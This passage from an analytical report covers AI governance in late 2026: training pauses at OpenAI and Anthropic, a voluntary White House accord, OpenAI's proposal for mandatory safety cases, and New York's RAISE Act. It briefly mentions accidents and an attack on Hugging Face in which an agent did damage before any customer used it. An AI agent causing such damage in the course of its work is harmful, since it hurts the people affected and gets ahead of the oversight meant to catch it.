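Anthropic paused some of its training that summer even without the old pledge, evidently more because of the accidents than because of its written policy. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Irving told Reuters that this was not enough. In his view, the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate, and any of them could stop on its own.

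On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026).

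In September 2026, OpenAI called for stronger, mandatory national rules and proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training their most advanced models. The table lists this alongside the other changes.

| Change | Part of the core it affects | Binding? | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reaches 8.3% of conference papers | Publishing | No | Researchers or funders lose interest |
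| August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Training, for a few weeks | No | The companies' own decision to resume |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use | No | OpenAI's own view of its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Release | No | OpenAI could release it later |
| White House accord | Company oversight of training and release | No | A signatory could ignore it without penalty |
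| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Training | Only if it becomes law | A later government could repeal the law |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will legally require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. That should make it harder to hide an accident like the one in July. But publishing a protocol is much easier than stopping a training run, and a company can comply in full while building a system that its critics consider reckless.

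The safety-case proposal would go further than a veto on releases, which matters because an agent can do damage before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It would also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since competitors in the same country would face the same rule, although foreign competitors would face one only if their governments agreed to something similar.

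The rule's effect would depend largely on who judged the safety cases. If developers approved their own, the rule would add paperwork to decisions they already make. A regulator would need specialists who could find the weak step in an argument, and many of them work for the companies or depend on them for access. The rule could also favour OpenAI, which proposed it and can spare people to write a long safety case, while a small rival may not be able to. Fligstein and McAdam would expect incumbents to support rules that suit them. That possible advantage is a reason to examine the details closely, but a burdensome rule can still be a good one if the danger is real.

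Congress had little chance to act quickly, because the House was in recess until November. A federal law would also normally need Trump's signature. On the day he signed the voluntary accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).
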